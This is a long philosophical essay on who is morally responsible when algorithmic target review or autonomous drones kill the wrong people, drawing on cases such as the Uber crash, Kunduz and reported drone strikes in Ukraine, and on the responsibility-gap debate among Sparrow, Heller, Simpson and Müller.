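The short review prevents three wrong strikes, which is worthwhile, but anyone who heard that a person had reviewed every target would probably expect more. The benefit is also easy to lose. If the commander, reassured by the review, has the program propose 143 targets instead of 100, the reviewer will approve about ten wrong ones, as many as there were on the original list before review.

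If nobody could catch more than three of the ten mistakes in twenty seconds, the reviewer is not to blame for missing the other seven. But if she knows these figures, she knows she will wrongly approve about seven of every hundred entries. She can't avoid that by trying harder, but she can ask for more time, report the error rate or refuse the work. If she does none of these, she may be partly to blame for going along with a bad arrangement. How much depends on what she would have risked by objecting.

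The time limit excuses Felix less. John Locke imagined a man who wakes in a locked room with someone he has longed to see, and gladly stays. The man cannot leave, but he stays because he wants to. Similarly, if Felix has only twenty seconds but would have checked nothing in twenty minutes, the time limit does not explain his failure to check. It may still affect whether he could have saved the baker, but it is no defence against the charge that he did not care.

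### When approval is a formality

Approving a target is a real decision only if the evidence could lead the operator to say no. She therefore needs some evidence besides the program's conclusion, and enough time to use it. Her refusal must also be able to affect whether the strike happens. If a supervisor sends every rejected target to other operators until one approves it, her refusal achieves little except that someone else approves the strike.

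An army could test whether its reviewers really check targets by planting entries it knows to be wrong and counting how many of them the reviewers reject. Counting all rejections would not be enough, because a reviewer can reject targets at random. The reviewer in the example rejects 7.5 of every 100 targets, including 3 of the 10 mistakes. Rejecting the same number at random would catch fewer than one mistake on average. Her review is therefore poor but not a formality, while the Israeli officer who called himself a stamp of approval was describing something closer to one.

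An operator who approves targets only as a formality is less responsible when one turns out to be wrong, because his superiors gave him no way to find out. But his approval lets them say that a person examined the target. If he knows that nobody did, he is helping to mislead anyone who relies on that assurance, including the pilot. He may be junior and have little choice, but if he says in his defense that the approval was only a formality, he is partly admitting that he helped to mislead them.

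### Blaming the nearest person

When a complex system fails, people often blame whoever was closest to the controls. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares these operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person who had little control takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people behind it.

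One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the reactor core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed human error in a front-page headline. But the control room had no gauge that directly measured this water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which misled them. The managers had also ignored a filter that kept clogging.

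In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to the crew. One of the junior pilots raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The plane stalled, and all 228 people on board died. News reports concentrated on the pilots, though Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other planes. The two junior pilots had spent most of their careers watching an autopilot fly, so they had little practice taking over when it stopped.

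Elish's last main case is a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking. Devitt adds that a year earlier the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The safety driver was looking down shortly before the crash, and police said she had been streaming a television show. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber.

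Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians had no way of knowing anything was wrong. Investigators had also had months to find the cause before the public heard about the accidents.

Elish describes how people assign blame and does not claim that the operators did nothing wrong. The driver should have been watching the road, even if Uber should have known that people left alone to watch a machine stop paying attention. Unlike those operators, the officer approves a strike in order to kill someone. If she kills the wrong man, she may be taking blame for a misidentification she had little control over, but she cannot say that the killing itself was an accident.

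Devitt applies Elish's idea to soldiers. Armies tend to blame unlawful killing on "bad apples", who meant to do it, or "mad apples", who lost their judgement. Devitt adds "cooked apples", decent people whom an army puts in situations where they can hardly make good decisions. Such operators may stop caring or take the blame for what they could not control, and some suffer moral injury.

Devitt's military example is the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. The army disciplined the aircrew and the special forces team on the ground, among others. Devitt argues that nobody at higher levels took responsibility for the systems that had led to the attack, though a general was among those disciplined. The charity asked who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible and did not get an answer.

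Devitt wants operators to feel responsible for their decisions, but not more responsible than they are, and proposes interviewing them about each step, including when they felt responsible, free to apply their own judgement, and capable of deciding. Their answers would not show how much blame they deserved, because a careless operator may still feel capable. But if many operators report having no real choice at the same step, the army has found a point where it is putting them in an impossible position.

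### The commander who set the pace

In the hypothetical review, a longer check would have caught five more of the ten mistakes, so whoever imposed the twenty-second limit must explain five wrong strikes. A commander usually has more control and knowledge than an operator. He can spend days deciding on the time limit, test the program on a sample, and see error rates that an operator looking at one entry cannot. Devitt draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who argues that armies often call civilian deaths accidents when they are predictable results of rules and procedures. If the commander knew the figures, he could not call the seven wrong strikes accidents, even though he could not have named any of the victims.

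The person who set the time limit may have had a good reason. If enemy rockets were about to land on a town, twenty seconds might be all anyone had, and neither he nor the operator would be to blame for a mistake they had no time to catch. But if he set the limit to produce more targets per day, he chose to accept the extra deaths. A British Supreme Court judgment about soldiers' safety, which Devitt quotes, makes a similar distinction between decisions made before deployment, when there was time to weigh the risks, and decisions made in contact with the enemy.

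In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) distinguishes procedural correctness from responsibility of conscience. A commander is procedurally correct if he used a certified system and followed the rules. To meet the responsibility of conscience, he must also judge for himself whether to use force and accept that he will answer for the result. Filler gives the example of an algorithm that has learned in cities to flag certain behaviour as hostile. The same behaviour may be ordinary in the countryside, so the algorithm can work as its makers intended and still flag farmers. A commander who relies on its certification there has followed the procedure but has not asked whether the algorithm suits the place.

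Filler fears that scores and validation steps will work as a "moral car wash", letting leaders feel that a killing was technically authorised and not really theirs. He also thinks that logging every step does not by itself make anyone accountable, though the log gives investigators evidence against the people who are. Both points matter in the audited version of Daniel's case, because his log would show no faults.

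Filler values guilt and hesitation as signs that a leader takes responsibility seriously. They may be, but Nora hesitates and still checks nothing, and Daniel can take full responsibility without feeling guilty. Filler's distinction requires people who would stop a strike for a good reason even when the procedure allowed it to go ahead, whether or not they have these feelings.

Filler argues that as weapons become faster, responsibility shifts from the person who carries out an attack to the people who set its limits. He compares the commander to a navy captain who loses her command because her ship negligently collided with another while she was asleep. The comparison is helpful, but it conflates two of Hart's senses of responsibility. The captain answers for the ship because that is her job. Whether she also deserves moral blame depends on, for example, whether she trained the watch badly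 or left exhausted people in charge. A commander likewise answers for every strike made under his rules, but he deserves blame only for what he knew, or should have known, about those rules.

### Is there enough blame to go round?

Filler holds developers responsible for foreseeable flaws in a system, operators for judging the situation in front of them, commanders for authorising the system's use, and states for the laws and institutions that govern it. Filler argues that this division puts responsibility where the authority lies, and rejects the possible objection that sharing blame among so many people leaves each with too little for anyone to take seriously.

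He is right that one person's blame does not shrink because someone else is also to blame. If two men push a third off a cliff, both are murderers. How much blame each deserves depends on what he did, what he knew and what he could have done, and a second culprit does not change those facts. Otherwise a commander could halve an operator's blame by hiring another operator to approve the same list. For the same reason, the commander's fault in setting the pace does not excuse Felix, who ignored the time he had. It may partly excuse the reviewer who had twenty seconds, but only because the time limit restricted what she could find out.

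Sharing the work can reduce each person's blame when they reasonably rely on each other. The analyst may assume that the operator will check the phone, while the operator assumes that the analyst already has. If both had good grounds for the assumption, each is guilty of a small fault at most, and the two faults together don't make either of them a serious wrongdoer. Whoever arranged the work deserves much more blame than either of them if he told each that the other was checking, or never asked whether anybody was. If he also took care, and nobody could reasonably have foreseen the mistake, several people may owe the baker's family an explanation even though none of them deserves much blame.

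## When no person picks the target, is anyone responsible?

Unlike the officer with the list, who approved one man's death, a soldier who launches an autonomous weapon approves a search, and he has usually never seen the name, face or phone record of anyone it kills. He still acts on purpose and could have refused, but it is less clear whether he knows enough about what the weapon will do to be responsible for each death.

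### Two reports from Ukraine

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, says that Ukrainian forces tested ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024, and that the drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with their own software and killed Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes the claim, which became public on 10 June 2026. The claim rests on his word alone. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* repeats his account but names no other witness. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, and its official position is that it does not field such weapons.

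The evidence for a Russian strike two years later is better. On 6 July 2026 about six small drones flew towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front. One hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation into their deaths. Ukrainian specialists said the drones carried cameras but had no antennas for reaching an operator and were not transmitting radio signals. In the wreckage they found a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. It held pictures of the terrain and code that, they said, showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, the drone was most likely looking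 for propane tanks.

The reporters saw and photographed two drones that had failed to explode, but their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* adds that Nvidia recognised its minicomputer in the photographs. The missing antennas suggest that nobody steered the drones in flight, but they do not show that software selected the target, since a missile flying to fixed coordinates needs no antenna either. The evidence that software selected the target is the code, and the account of what the code does comes from specialists on one side of the war.

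Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called this the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killed civilians. Broader claims to a "first" are risky because Heller wrote in 2023 that armed forces had already used weapons with a fully autonomous mode in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. He admitted, however, that nobody could tell whether the Russian and Ukrainian drones he discussed had ever flown in that mode. La Nación's *Rusia prueba en Ucrania drones con IA capaces de elegir por sí* reports that Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said his country had tested a fully autonomous system for months against fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea, without harming civilians. More commonly, on both sides, an operator picks the target and software only guides the drone through its last seconds of flight.

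If the Ukrainian account is right, responsibility for the Zaporizhzhia deaths is easier to assign than the headlines suggest. The drone missed its target, but somebody had sent explosives to a petrol station in a city, next to a building where people lived. That person could have known the attack might kill them without knowing which tank the software would pick. A responsibility gap is much more likely when a weapon kills someone whom the people behind it neither aimed at nor had reason to think it would hit.

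### Not the programmer, not the commander, not the machine

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in 2004. When engineers design a machine to adapt its behaviour to its surroundings, he argued, nobody can fully predict what it will do, and so sometimes nobody is responsible for what it does. Robert Sparrow applied a version of this to war in "Killer Robots" (2007). He imagined an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, reconstruct Sparrow's reasoning, which runs roughly like this:

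1. An army may not use a weapon that is likely to kill people wrongly unless someone is responsible for those killings.
2. A sufficiently autonomous weapon is likely to kill some people wrongly.
3. The designers are not responsible, because they built the weapon to learn and to act in ways they cannot predict or control.
4. The commander is not responsible, because the weapon did something she did not order, as a disobedient soldier might.
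5. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
6. Nobody else is responsible either.
7. Therefore an army may not use such a weapon.

Sparrow uses "autonomy" in a demanding sense: an autonomous agent acts for reasons and chooses its own ends, to a greater or lesser degree. Someone else is responsible for what an agent with very little autonomy does, while a fully autonomous agent is responsible for its own actions. Sparrow thinks some agents, including most teenagers, fall in between. They are competent enough to relieve their minders of responsibility but not competent enough to bear it themselves.

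The Zaporizhzhia drone was well outside this grey area. As the Ukrainians describe it, it compared camera images with a category of object, and a machine that does only this cannot disobey anyone. Matthias's argument requires only that a machine adapt. But most current systems learn from fixed data before anyone uses them, and according to the Homeland Security News Wire article, neither Ukrainian case involved a weapon that kept learning in battle. So neither report describes the weapon that Sparrow had in mind. A more modest worry is that even a program that has stopped learning can still fail in surroundings its makers never tested.

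Sparrow compares his robots to child soldiers, who also fall in the grey area. Simpson and Müller use the same comparison to argue against him. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that began in Uganda, abducted children and sent them to kill, and few people would say nobody was responsible for those killings. Its leader, Joseph Kony, was responsible, along with the adults who helped him. Similarly, an adult who gives a learner the keys to a car and lets him drive off alone is negligent, and the learner's partial competence is no defence.

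Simpson and Müller do accept that children's actions sometimes leave a gap in responsibility. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys murdered the toddler James Bulger. If the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen the murder, Simpson and Müller think nobody was fully responsible for his death. Kony, by contrast, supplied both the weapons and the task. A commander who releases a half-competent machine does the same, so she cannot excuse herself by saying that it acted on its own. The comparison is a weaker objection to Sparrow's argument if she had good evidence that the machine was fully competent and it then failed in a new way.

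### Aiming at a kind of target

Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the air defence of Zaporizhzhia, said, "Machines are making decisions to strike." Heller thinks this way of talking is misleading. He argues that an autonomous weapon only carries out rules people have given it, such as to fire when the camera image matches a stored one with a probability above 95 per cent and otherwise to keep searching. On his view, whoever chose the kinds of people and objects the weapon would attack has decided to kill. Heller notes that Sparrow has since written something similar, allowing that a robot might be a tool one person uses to try to kill another whose identity is not yet settled.

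The International Committee of the Red Cross objects that the person who activates an autonomous weapon does not intend each specific attack. A commander who orders an attack on a particular armoured vehicle, at a particular street corner, now, intends to attack that vehicle. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon intends only that it attack vehicles of a certain type, somewhere within so many square kilometres, in the next few minutes or hours.

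Heller replies that militaries have fought this way for decades without anyone objecting on ethical grounds. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks out any submarine within its range once a helicopter has dropped it on a sonar contact. During the Cold War, the CAPTOR mine lay in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a Soviet submarine. Gunners laying down barrage fire aim to fill an area with shells and may have no particular target.

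A person can be responsible for killing people he never picked out. A man who leaves a bomb on a train murders everyone it kills, because he intended to kill whoever was on board. But if a soldier sends out a weapon to destroy tanks and it kills a farmer on a tractor, he did not intend the farmer's death, even in this general sense. Whether he is to blame depends on what he should have expected, including how often the weapon mistakes tractors for tanks and whether anyone was likely to be ploughing.

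Heller's comparisons are weaker here. Civilians seldom travel by submarine, so a torpedo that attacks any submarine will rarely kill one. Gunners firing a barrage know which ground they will hit and when, so someone can check beforehand whether people live there. A weapon that searches fifty square kilometres of farmland for a day has neither safeguard, though one that searches a single square kilometre of empty desert for ten minutes may be safer than a barrage. Heller is right that no sharp line separates autonomous weapons from older ones, but the person who launches a weapon must be able to judge what it will encounter, and this becomes harder the less he specifies about the target, place and time.

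### What the person who launches it can know

Suppose the officer, instead of working through her list, sends ten drones into a valley to attack armed men for two hours. She has no radio link to the drones. She may have far longer than twenty seconds to think, but she makes one decision for the whole attack instead of one for each man. She can refuse the mission or limit its area and duration. Once the drones have gone, she cannot reject a doubtful target or see a fighter throw down his rifle.

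So if she cares about the people in the valley, she has to show it before the launch. She might ask whether the local shepherds carry rifles, whether the software can recognise a man who is surrendering, and what happens to a drone that has found nothing after two hours. If she asks none of this, she is as careless as Felix was with the baker, whether she dreads the launch or feels nothing about it.

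She may never learn whom she killed. An operator who approves a strike can look it up afterwards, but a drone with no data link may leave no video or log, according to the Small Wars Journal article. What she learns later does not reduce her blame for the first launch, which depends on what she knew or should have found out at the time, but it matters more for later launches. Heller remarks that an operator who keeps using a weapon after it has behaved unpredictably can hardly plead ignorance. An operator who deliberately avoids learning how her weapons behave should not be able to plead it either. If she is a decent person, she may, like the Norman archers after Hastings, have reason for regret without knowing how many people she killed.

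The person who knew enough to prevent a wrongful death may also be someone other than the one who activated the weapon. Heller imagines a weapon that mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it had no idea it could make this mistake, but the programmer who tested it knew. The example supports the view that the more people work on a weapon, the better the chance that one of them knew enough to be to blame. Some critics argue the opposite, that having so many people involved makes it hard to hold anyone responsible.

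The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) replies to the gap argument by appealing to collective responsibility. By this he usually means joint responsibility, in which each person who contributes to a shared end is responsible for the result together with the others. This account fits the deaths that an army sets out to cause. Programmers, commanders and operators may all have worked towards killing enemy soldiers, and none of them can disown those deaths by saying that he did only part of the work. But none of them was working towards the deaths of the policemen, so we can hold them jointly responsible for those deaths only if each of them did something wrong. The programmer kept quiet about the uniforms. The officer may have failed to ask about known faults, or she may have asked and received a false answer, in which case joint responsibility gives us no reason to blame her.

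### Failures outside the tolerance

Some failures will surprise everyone, however careful they were. Simpson and Müller compare these with failures in ordinary engineering. A bridge has a *tolerance level*, the degree of reliability it ought to have, all things considered. It might have to stand for a hundred years, survive a moderate earthquake and carry vehicles of up to five tons. If a seven-ton lorry brings it down, the driver is responsible, and if it falls because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is. But if it falls in a flood that comes once in 300 years, the deaths may be nobody's fault, because a stronger bridge would have used money that could have done more good elsewhere.

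For some products, we cannot tell from one failure whether they meet the required standard. Simpson and Müller give the example of a malaria drug that is allowed to cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in a thousand. One hallucinating patient does not show that the drug is too dangerous, because we would also have to know how many others took it. Weapons that recognise targets are similar. Even if all ten drones at Chasiv Yar killed only the right people, the true error rate could still be about one in four. After a hundred attacks without a mistake, it could still be about 3 per cent.

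Simpson and Müller conclude that autonomous weapons leave a *blameworthiness gap*, because a weapon will sometimes kill the wrong person without anyone deserving blame. They don't think this makes the weapons impermissible. In their view the crucial question is whether an army distributes the risks fairly, and they argue that some autonomous weapons would pass this test. They therefore reject the first premise of Sparrow's argument, that an army may not use a weapon unless someone is responsible for its wrongful killings.

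A method of attack can reduce total deaths and still be unfair. Suppose an infantry assault would probably kill four of the attacking soldiers and six bystanders, while a drone assault would kill no soldiers and eight bystanders. The drones would save two lives overall, but the army would be protecting its own soldiers by putting more civilians in danger, and the civilians could reasonably object. If the drones killed only three bystanders, people living nearby would have good reason to prefer them, even if no one was to blame for those three deaths.

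The comparison with bridges is limited because an enemy, unlike a river, will look for weak points. He can use camouflage and decoys to confuse a weapon's software, and he may dress his men as civilians or park his vehicles beside a school. A commander can't predict each trick, but she knows to expect some. Failures that would be freak events in engineering are therefore partly foreseeable in war, and more of them will be somebody's fault.

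Heller approaches the same problem by comparing machines with soldiers. In his account, a soldier who attacks an ambulance because he honestly believes it is a tank is not guilty of a war crime, even if his mistake was grossly negligent. The same is true of a soldier who shoots a small child after mistaking a stuffed toy for a grenade. Armies therefore already cause wrongful deaths for which no court can convict anyone, and Heller thinks what matters is whether autonomous weapons would cause more of them.

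That is a fair reply to someone worried about criminal trials, but we blame people for negligence more readily than courts convict them of it. We might well blame the soldier who shot the child if he had had time to look again. He can also tell the family what he saw, and they can judge whether they believe him. But if a drone kills a child in a similar mistake, everyone involved may be able to say truthfully that they had never heard of the child.

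### Taking responsibility in advance

The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested that a commander could accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever the weapon does, as a condition of her post. This might work as a rule of military discipline, but it is doubtful that blame can move from one person to another by agreement. Suppose that she tests the weapon thoroughly and restricts it to a small area, and it then fails in a way that no one could have predicted. Her agreement to take the blame doesn't mean she was careless.

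Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard say that such a person makes a *moral gambit*. She designs or deploys a weapon without knowing everything it might do, hopes that nothing terrible will happen, and accepts that she will be responsible if it does. They think this is permissible for non-lethal autonomous weapons but not for lethal ones. One reason to be stricter about lethal weapons is that the commander risks her reputation and perhaps her career, while the people in the valley may lose their lives, and her willingness to take the blame does not help them.

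Their description also helps explain why she might deserve blame after all. If the odds of a wrongful killing were high, or if she had not tried to find out what they were, she was reckless to launch the weapon and would be to blame even if she had signed nothing. If the odds were low and the reason for attacking was good, she took the sort of risk artillery commanders take every day.

Maximilian Kiener asks whether a person can take on responsibility at will, the way someone can give permission just by saying so. He rejects Champagne and Tonkens's view that a commander can make herself liable to blame in this way. But he thinks she can make herself *answerable*, even after the harm has happened. The driver who swerved into a parked car to avoid a boy was answerable to its owner without being to blame. Similarly, a new hospital director might meet the family of a patient who died before she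 was appointed and promise to find out what went wrong. Nobody thinks she caused the death, but from then on she owes the family an explanation, and they can complain if she does not give one.

Kiener's proposal cannot make anyone blameworthy, so it leaves Simpson and Müller's blameworthiness gap open. It does give the families someone to ask, when they would otherwise have nobody. But a commander cannot explain a death she never hears about, so if she promises to answer for her drones, she needs to record what they attack and send someone to inspect the places they hit. If the army refuses to do this, the promise gives the families little.

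### Blaming the machine

Sparrow argues that the machine cannot be held responsible because nobody can punish it. Punishment requires something that can suffer or have its desires frustrated. If engineers built such a machine, he argues, its life would probably matter morally, and an army would then gain nothing morally by sending it to war in place of a soldier.

A machine might deserve blame even if no one can punish it, so the argument moves too quickly from punishment to blame. People still blame Himmler, who killed himself before anyone could try him. A better reason to excuse the weapons that exist now is that they lack attitudes toward people. A drone that matches images has no attitude toward anyone, so a quality-of-will theorist would find nothing in it to blame. It is even simpler than Psychlops, Watson's imaginary creature, which judged that its victims were tasty.

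Suppose engineers added a rule that the drone must not fire when its camera detects a child. It would then hold back when it detected one, much as Fischer and Ravizza's responsible agent would. But it would hold back just as reliably for any other object the engineers had specified instead, because it responds only to a shape. It can't recognise, as a responsible person can, why a child's presence is a reason not to fire. Heller mentions a small group of legal scholars who think an autonomous weapon could act with the guilty state of mind that war crimes require. He disagrees with them, as do most writers on both sides of the debate.

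A more capable machine might be harder to excuse. Imagine one that felt nothing but could discuss its orders, object to some of them, and change its plans when it learned who was in a house. The main theories do not excuse a man who feels nothing for others if he can recognise moral reasons and act on them. If the machine could truly do the same, it would be inconsistent to excuse it merely for its lack of feeling. Yet the condition claim implies that it could never be responsible, however well it reasoned.

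It would be difficult to establish that a machine could recognise a death as a reason for anything. Blair's test did not settle what imprisoned psychopaths understood about right and wrong. A machine that had learned from human writing could give excellent answers about the value of life, but those answers would be weak evidence that it recognised such reasons.

Even if such a machine did deserve blame, that would not excuse the people who used it. If a commander sends a soldier into a crowded village knowing that the soldier is indifferent to civilians, both are to blame for what the commander could expect to happen there. The commander would be no less to blame if he had sent a machine.

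## Is it wrong to leave killing to a machine that cannot care?

Suppose the ten drones the officer sent into the valley kill only fighters who are liable to be attacked, spare anyone who surrenders, and harm fewer shepherds than a patrol of soldiers would have. The officer accepts that she must answer for the attack. Many people would still object to it because the drones could not care whether anyone died.

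This objection draws on the duty claim and the respect claim. The duty claim, that a person ought to feel certain things after killing, gives little reason to reject the weapon, since the officer can feel them. The respect claim, that those who die are owed a killer who can understand what he takes from them, is more serious. But its most careful defenders apply it only to machines far more sophisticated than the drones in Ukraine, and they rely on a disputed theory of why soldiers are permitted to kill each other.

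The assumption that the drones are perfect is generous. Schwarz and Renic, in a 2025 reply to Heller, call the belief that such weapons will one day behave better than soldiers "an article of faith". But the assumption lets us consider the machine's lack of feeling separately from its mistakes. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins call an objection *deontological* if it would count against autonomous weapons even when they achieved an army's legitimate aims with the fewest casualties on every side.

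### If nobody loses sleep

In *Army of None*, Scharre asks what it would reveal about us if we fought a war and no one slept uneasily afterwards. The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer similarly argue that an army that leaves killing to machines outsources the moral burden, because no soldier has to live with being responsible.

A drone has no duties, so it cannot fail in one by feeling nothing. The objection that a machine cannot care must therefore be about people. It could mean either that nobody is left who ought to feel distress over the killing, or that the people who ought to feel it will not.

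Heller argues that people are still involved, because someone programmed the weapon and someone activated it. He sees no reason to think these people do not understand the gravity of what they did. They may feel less than a soldier who killed at close range, but he considers this a difference of degree. They may also feel a special burden because the weapon is so powerful. Alexander predicted much the same about operators, though nobody has tested the prediction.

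Heller also doubts that soldiers usually carry the burden that Rosert and Sauer want to preserve. He argues that very few people in a firefight think about what it means to take a life, because most of them want to survive. He adds that people who kill from a distance often feel little afterwards, citing the lower rates of PTSD among drone crews than among troops in close combat, and a drone pilot who compared his work to a video game. He quotes another man, whom he identifies as a drone pilot, as saying that killing people was like squashing an ant. But that remark seems to have come from Steven Green, an infantryman whose case shows that soldiers can be callous at close range too. Green made the remark to a reporter in Iraq in 2006 and was later convicted of murdering an Iraqi family.

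Heller's argument about firefights is a good answer to anyone who thinks a soldier must feel distress as he shoots. It does not count against the duty claim, which allows the distress to come later, as Heller accepts it sometimes does. His evidence about remote killing shows at most that many people do not feel distress, and they may still have a duty to feel it.

His point about the people who activate the weapon is more damaging, because it means the duty claim still applies to someone. If ten infantrymen had each killed one fighter in the valley, each would have had one death to regret, whereas the officer has ten. She may know less about the dead than the infantrymen would have, but she can still be sorry that they died.

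Scharre's question may really be about the country that sent the officer. When a whole company comes home from a war, a hundred families live with someone who took part in it, and some of them hear what it was like. If one officer launches the drones from a headquarters, hardly any families do. Citizens who never meet a person troubled by the killing might support the next war more readily. This is a version of the restraint claim, and nobody has tested it, but Heller concedes something close to it. He thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that by reducing casualties they will make it easier for democracies to go to war, though he adds that most weapons of the past century have had that effect.

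Schwarz and Renic reply that critics can oppose autonomous weapons without believing that soldiers are good or usually reflect on what they do. They argue that only a human being can experience the moral weight of a decision to kill, and that an autonomous weapon takes over a role that used to depend on human judgement. They question whether programming a weapon in advance, without knowing exactly whom it will attack, involves as much judgement as deciding in the moment. Heller had compared autonomous weapons with "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot at a suspected enemy position to make the enemy move or shoot back. Schwarz and Renic answer that a soldier who does this may not know who is there but understands what it is to kill a person.

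The officer understands that too when she launches the drones, but she has no chance to apply her understanding to a particular man. Schwarz and Renic have therefore found a real difference between her and the soldier, but it concerns judgement. This difference gives an army reason to let someone watch the attack and interrupt it, though it doesn't show that anyone has to be distressed by the attack.

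### Gravity and sacrifice

Christof Heyns, a lawyer who reported to the United Nations on unlawful killings, thought that a machine "without morality or mortality" could not treat a decision to use force with the seriousness it deserves, even if it was more accurate than a person. He wanted a human being to make a new decision in each case. Otherwise, he argued, killing becomes a mechanical process that treats the person killed as an object.

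Heller answers that armies already kill people in this way. The British Brimstone missile can search for a tank by its radar signature after launch. Heller says most American drone killings have been *signature strikes*, in which the crew attacks a group of men without knowing who they are, because their behaviour fits a pattern associated with terrorists. He thinks the people who carry out these attacks are no more aware of their victims as human beings than a commander who activates an autonomous weapon is.

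This answer works only if the older methods are acceptable. Someone who agrees with Heyns could say that signature strikes are also wrong, and that armies have merely grown used to them. It is harder to object when a crew sees a column of enemy tanks and fires a missile that selects one of them on its own. The crew has decided to make that attack, and it would be odd to insist that they also choose which tank to hit. The gravity of killing gives them a reason to consider whether anyone in the column should die, but it does not settle whether they must decide about each tank separately.

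Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn base their objection on military honour, which they say requires people to risk sacrifice. If there is no human in the loop, nobody risks anything. They compare a robot to a high-tech mousetrap, which is good enough for a mouse but not for a person. They also argue that fighting honourably is practical, because an enemy treated dishonourably may hate the other side too much to make peace.

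If killing were wrong unless the killer risked his life, snipers and missile crews would do wrong whenever they killed from safety. Heller points out that a soldier can obey the law and treat people humanely without exposing himself to danger. Strawser goes further and argues for a principle of unnecessary risk, on which it is wrong to order someone to risk death when the risk does nothing to achieve a good aim. He applies the principle only to those fighting a just war. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), an essay on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, draws on this principle and places drones in a long series of weapons, beginning with the spear, that have taken soldiers further from harm.

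According to Schwarz and Renic, few if any critics of autonomous weapons believe that a killer must risk his own life. In any case, taking that risk has little to do with caring about the people one kills. An infantryman may risk his life attacking an enemy he despises, and a drone pilot may grieve for people she kills from a safe distance.

Some writers base their argument on what the person under attack experiences. Ozlem Ulgen cites surveys from Yemen, where American drones operated for years, as evidence that people suffer more when a machine threatens them than when a soldier does. Heller replies that those drones had human pilots, and that someone about to die under a missile cannot tell whether a person or a program launched it. He also cites the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, who suggests that being killed by a person might be worse, because the victim knows that his killer could take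 pity on him and will not. These are guesses about what dying people feel. The respect claim does not depend on them, because people can be wronged without noticing it, for example when a colleague secretly reads their letters.

### The soldier who is not moved

In 2015 Purves, Jenkins and Strawser looked for an objection that applies to autonomous weapons but not driverless cars. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes their central example. A country defending itself against an invasion has a citizen who is a sociopath. He takes no pleasure in hurting people, but he does not see harm to others as a reason against doing something. He joins the army, perhaps because he loves following orders, and kills many enemy soldiers. He never attacks civilians or uses excessive force, but he has no moral reason for this restraint.

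The three philosophers pair the sociopath with a racist who hates the invaders' ethnic group and is delighted that the war lets him kill them legally, but who also follows the rules. They expect both men to trouble readers. They argue that anyone who objects to sending the sociopath to war should also object to sending an autonomous weapon, because it cannot act for moral reasons either. The argument rests on the principle that people must act for the right reasons when they decide matters of life and death. Dombrovszki points out that just war theory has traditionally required right intentions of those who take a country to war, and that requiring them for every act of every soldier goes further.

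A just killing probably does not become wrong because the killer feels nothing. Suppose a policeman shoots a gunman to save a hostage, and he feels nothing for the gunman or hates him for his race. If that made the shooting wrong, a colleague who knew about it would have a reason to knock the gun from his hand, and the hostage would die. It is more plausible that the policeman is right to shoot but that there is something badly wrong with him, for which his chief might dismiss him the next day. If a decent officer beside him had an equally clear shot, we might prefer that she take it, but that preference would not make his shot wrong.

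Another reason to be uneasy about the sociopath is that a soldier can follow every rule and still kill people whom a better man would have spared. If Scharre was right about the law, his team could lawfully have shot the girl with the goats, but the thought did not occur to them. The sociopath would have had no reason to spare her. An autonomous weapon might also kill such people while following the rules, which is a good reason not to send either of them where the rules are likely to permit such killings. But this objection concerns who dies, so it does not apply in the valley, where we assume the drones kill only the people they should.

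A machine also cannot act for the wrong reasons, such as hatred of its target's ethnic group. Skerker and colleagues, two of whom wrote the 2015 paper with Strawser, accept this. They say that if most soldiers turned out to kill from evil motives, a concern with motives would favour replacing them with machines. The people who choose a machine's targets could still act out of hatred.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser allowed that their objection could be outweighed if autonomous weapons were expected to reduce civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000. They also anticipated the reply that some sociopaths get into every army. An army may be unable to keep all of them out, they said, but recruiting large numbers of them as a policy would be quite different, and deploying autonomous weapons would also be a policy.

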